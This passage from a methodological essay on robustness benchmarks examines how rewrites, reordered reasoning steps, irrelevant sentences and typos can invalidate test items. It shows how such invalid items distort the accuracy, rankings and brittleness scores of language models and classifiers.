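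Agreement between annotators matters most for vagueness, the most effective technique when the classifier had the evidence. One rewrite changed "Thanksgiving" to "holiday season". If a film opened at Christmas, this change makes a false claim about its opening true. The annotator found that 28 of the 30 vague claims kept their verdict, but a second person might have judged some of them differently.

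The effect of claims whose original verdict no longer holds after rewriting depends on how the attacker chooses among the rewrites. On one dataset of short claims, with the correct evidence supplied, a classifier related to BERT scored 94.3% on the original claims and 76.4% on rewrites made with a randomly chosen technique. If the original verdict no longer held for about 10% of the rewrites, they could explain at most about 10 points of the 18-point drop, leaving at least about 8 points unexplained.

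Leite and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries all 15 rewrites of a claim and keeps the one that misleads the classifier most. This lowered the classifier's accuracy to 16.4%. If each rewrite independently had a 9.78% chance of no longer fitting the claim's original verdict, 79% of claims would have at least one such rewrite among their 15, and the attacker would often choose it. These rewrites probably cluster in certain claims, which would lower the 79%, but the 16.4% figure still overstates the classifier's weakness by an unknown amount. To measure that amount, people would need to check the rewrites this attacker chose.

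The classifier also had only two answers, "true" and "false". When a rewrite makes a true claim impossible to verify, "false" counts as an error, and so would a refusal to decide. This may partly explain why random rewrites changed the classifier's answer to "false" on 39% of the true claims it had judged correctly, but to "true" on only 7% of the false ones. It can't be the main reason, because the annotator found far fewer than 39% of the claims impossible to verify.

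### Edited reasoning

Developers train some models using a process reward model, a program that scores each step of a worked solution. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested whether such programs respond to features unrelated to correctness. They edited solutions to mathematics problems in three ways: adding steps that repeat earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on one another, and inserting confident phrases such as "clearly".

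Three graduate researchers checked 500 edited solutions without knowing the scores or the kind of edit. They judged separately whether the final answer was unchanged and whether the reasoning still made sense. Their agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82.

| Edit | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
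| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Asking both questions was worthwhile because an edit can put one step of a solution before the step it relies on and still leave the right number at the end. A program that scores reasoning should mark such a solution down.

The final test kept 4,687 of the 5,000 solutions. People read only 500, and at these rates they would have found about 27 bad ones, so they can have rejected only a small part of the 313 that were removed. Others were removed because software could not parse them. Some invalid solutions probably remain among those that nobody read, especially reordered ones.

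Invalid edits are unlikely to explain the main results. One program, Math-Shepherd, raised its score by more than 10% for about a third of the reordered solutions. A damaged solution should get a lower score, so invalid edits would tend to reduce that share. But they could exaggerate the fall in the correlation between Math-Shepherd's scores and correct final answers, from 0.38 to about 0.23 after reordering, because Math-Shepherd may have correctly given some damaged solutions lower scores.

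### An irrelevant sentence in a mathematics problem

Adding a sentence leaves every original word in place, so researchers often assume that it cannot change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues added random web links or phrases such as "and true is true" to 1,013 of the 4,978 AdvGLUE test items and considered the results valid by definition, without having readers check them. Zhu and colleagues also left added sentences out of their human check. In their mathematics task, added sentences lowered models' scores by 13% to 15%, about as much as typos did.

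For "and true is true", the assumption is reasonable. Joining an obvious truth to a statement does not change what follows from it, although readers may wonder why it is there. A new fact in a mathematics problem has no such guarantee. Suppose a problem says that Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and asks how many apples she has. A test might add one of these sentences:

- **"Her brother is 12 years old."** Nobody has a reason to use this number, and the answer is still 70.
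- **"Six of Tuesday's apples were smaller than average."** The answer is still 70, but some readers may wonder whether to leave out the six.
- **"Six of Tuesday's apples were rotten."** Many people would reasonably answer 64.

GSM-NoOp, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at Apple, became well known for a problem like the one with small apples. A man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. The expected answer includes all the kiwis, but some models at the time subtracted the five smaller ones.

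The objection to such items is that people normally mention a fact because it matters, and school problems reinforce this expectation by usually requiring every number they give. A reader who subtracts the small kiwis may have understood the arithmetic and made a sensible guess about what the examiner wanted. The objection is weak in this case, because the question asks for a number of kiwis and a small kiwi is still a kiwi. It does hold for rotten apples, where "how many apples does she have" could mean usable ones. Each added sentence therefore needs its own check for whether it changes the correct answer.

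A human baseline would show how often readers have this doubt. One group would solve the original problems and another the edited ones, and both could mark a question as unclear. If both groups gave the expected answer equally often, ambiguity would not explain why the models subtracted. If many readers subtracted too, the researchers would have to ask them why, because some may have carelessly missed that size was irrelevant, while others may have assumed the question asked only about the full-sized ones. Only the second reason would point to an ambiguity in the question.

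### How recent models cope with typos

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, report that research on misspellings has declined since large language models arrived, and suggest that the cost of experiments has discouraged work on new defences. They distinguish natural misspellings, which come from real texts, from synthetic ones, which a program generates.

*Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, used synthetic typos to test models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. It put typos in the same group as split words, merged words and deleted function words. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost to the most harmful kind of edit in a group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

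| Model | Points lost to typos, spacing or deleted words | Points lost to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 9.4 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst type of edit in each group, which may not be typos. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2%. GPT-5 would probably have done better if the researchers had let it reason for longer.

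Romanou and colleagues did check their edited questions. As described earlier, their language-model judge rated 99.8% of the edits harmless, but its disagreements with three experts suggest a figure nearer 94%. Suppose a model answers 85% of the clean questions correctly and a quarter of the damaged ones, by guessing among four options. Damaged questions would lower its score by about 0.1 points if they made up 0.2% of the edited set, and by 3.6 points if they made up 6%. The larger loss is more than half of the 6.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 lost.

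Deleting function words can change the correct answer. NLTK's list of such words includes "not", and deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses the question.

*Brittlebench* did not search for typos that would fool a particular model. An attacker who searched for the worst typo in each question would probably do more damage, but the search would also favour typos that change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues did search for harmful typos, but searching against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they gave it the instructions that had fooled ChatGPT. GPT-4's average loss of 8% across all kinds of edit may therefore understate what a direct attack could do.

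### When invalid items make up most of the errors

A small share of invalid items hardly affects the score of a weak model but can account for most of the apparent errors of a strong one. Let v be the share of invalid items, A the model's reported accuracy and g the share of invalid items on which the model happens to give the old answer. The share of reported errors that come from invalid items is

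v(1 − g) / (1 − A)

Suppose 3% of the items in a 1,000-item test are invalid and the model never gives the old answer to them, so g is 0. The results are as follows.

| Reported accuracy | Reported errors | Errors from invalid items | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 97% | 30 | 30 | 100% |

A random check of this test would show that 97% of its items are valid, but most of the errors made by a model that scores 95% would come from the 3% that are invalid.

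Invalid items can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose one model gets 99% of the valid items right and always gives the new correct answer when an edit has changed it. It scores 96.0%, because the test marks it wrong on every invalid item. Another model gets only 98% of the valid items right but gives the old answer whenever an edit has changed it, perhaps because it memorized the original question. It scores 98.1% and ranks higher. Contrast sets would expose this fault, since they give a model credit for changing its answer when it should.

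Measures of consistency have the same weakness. Romanou and colleagues asked each model several versions of each question and split the variation in its results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the model getting some versions of a question right and others wrong. They define "brittleness" as the second part's share of the total variation. They note that it may include random variation, because they ran each version only once.

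Invalid edits would also count as brittleness. Suppose a model makes no mistakes, each question has 20 versions, and 3% of the versions, scattered at random, have the wrong answer attached. All the variation in the model's scores then comes from these invalid versions. About 95% of that variation is between versions of the same question, so the model would appear almost entirely brittle.

The remedy is to have people read the items that the best models get wrong, as Wu and colleagues did for older models. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 items, that means reading only 50. The readers should also see some items that the model got right, without being told how it did on any of them, because a model can be marked right for giving the original answer even when the edit has changed the correct one. Few readers could solve the hardest mathematics and science questions even in their original form.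 For those questions, the check has to be whether both versions pose the same problem, which readers can still judge.
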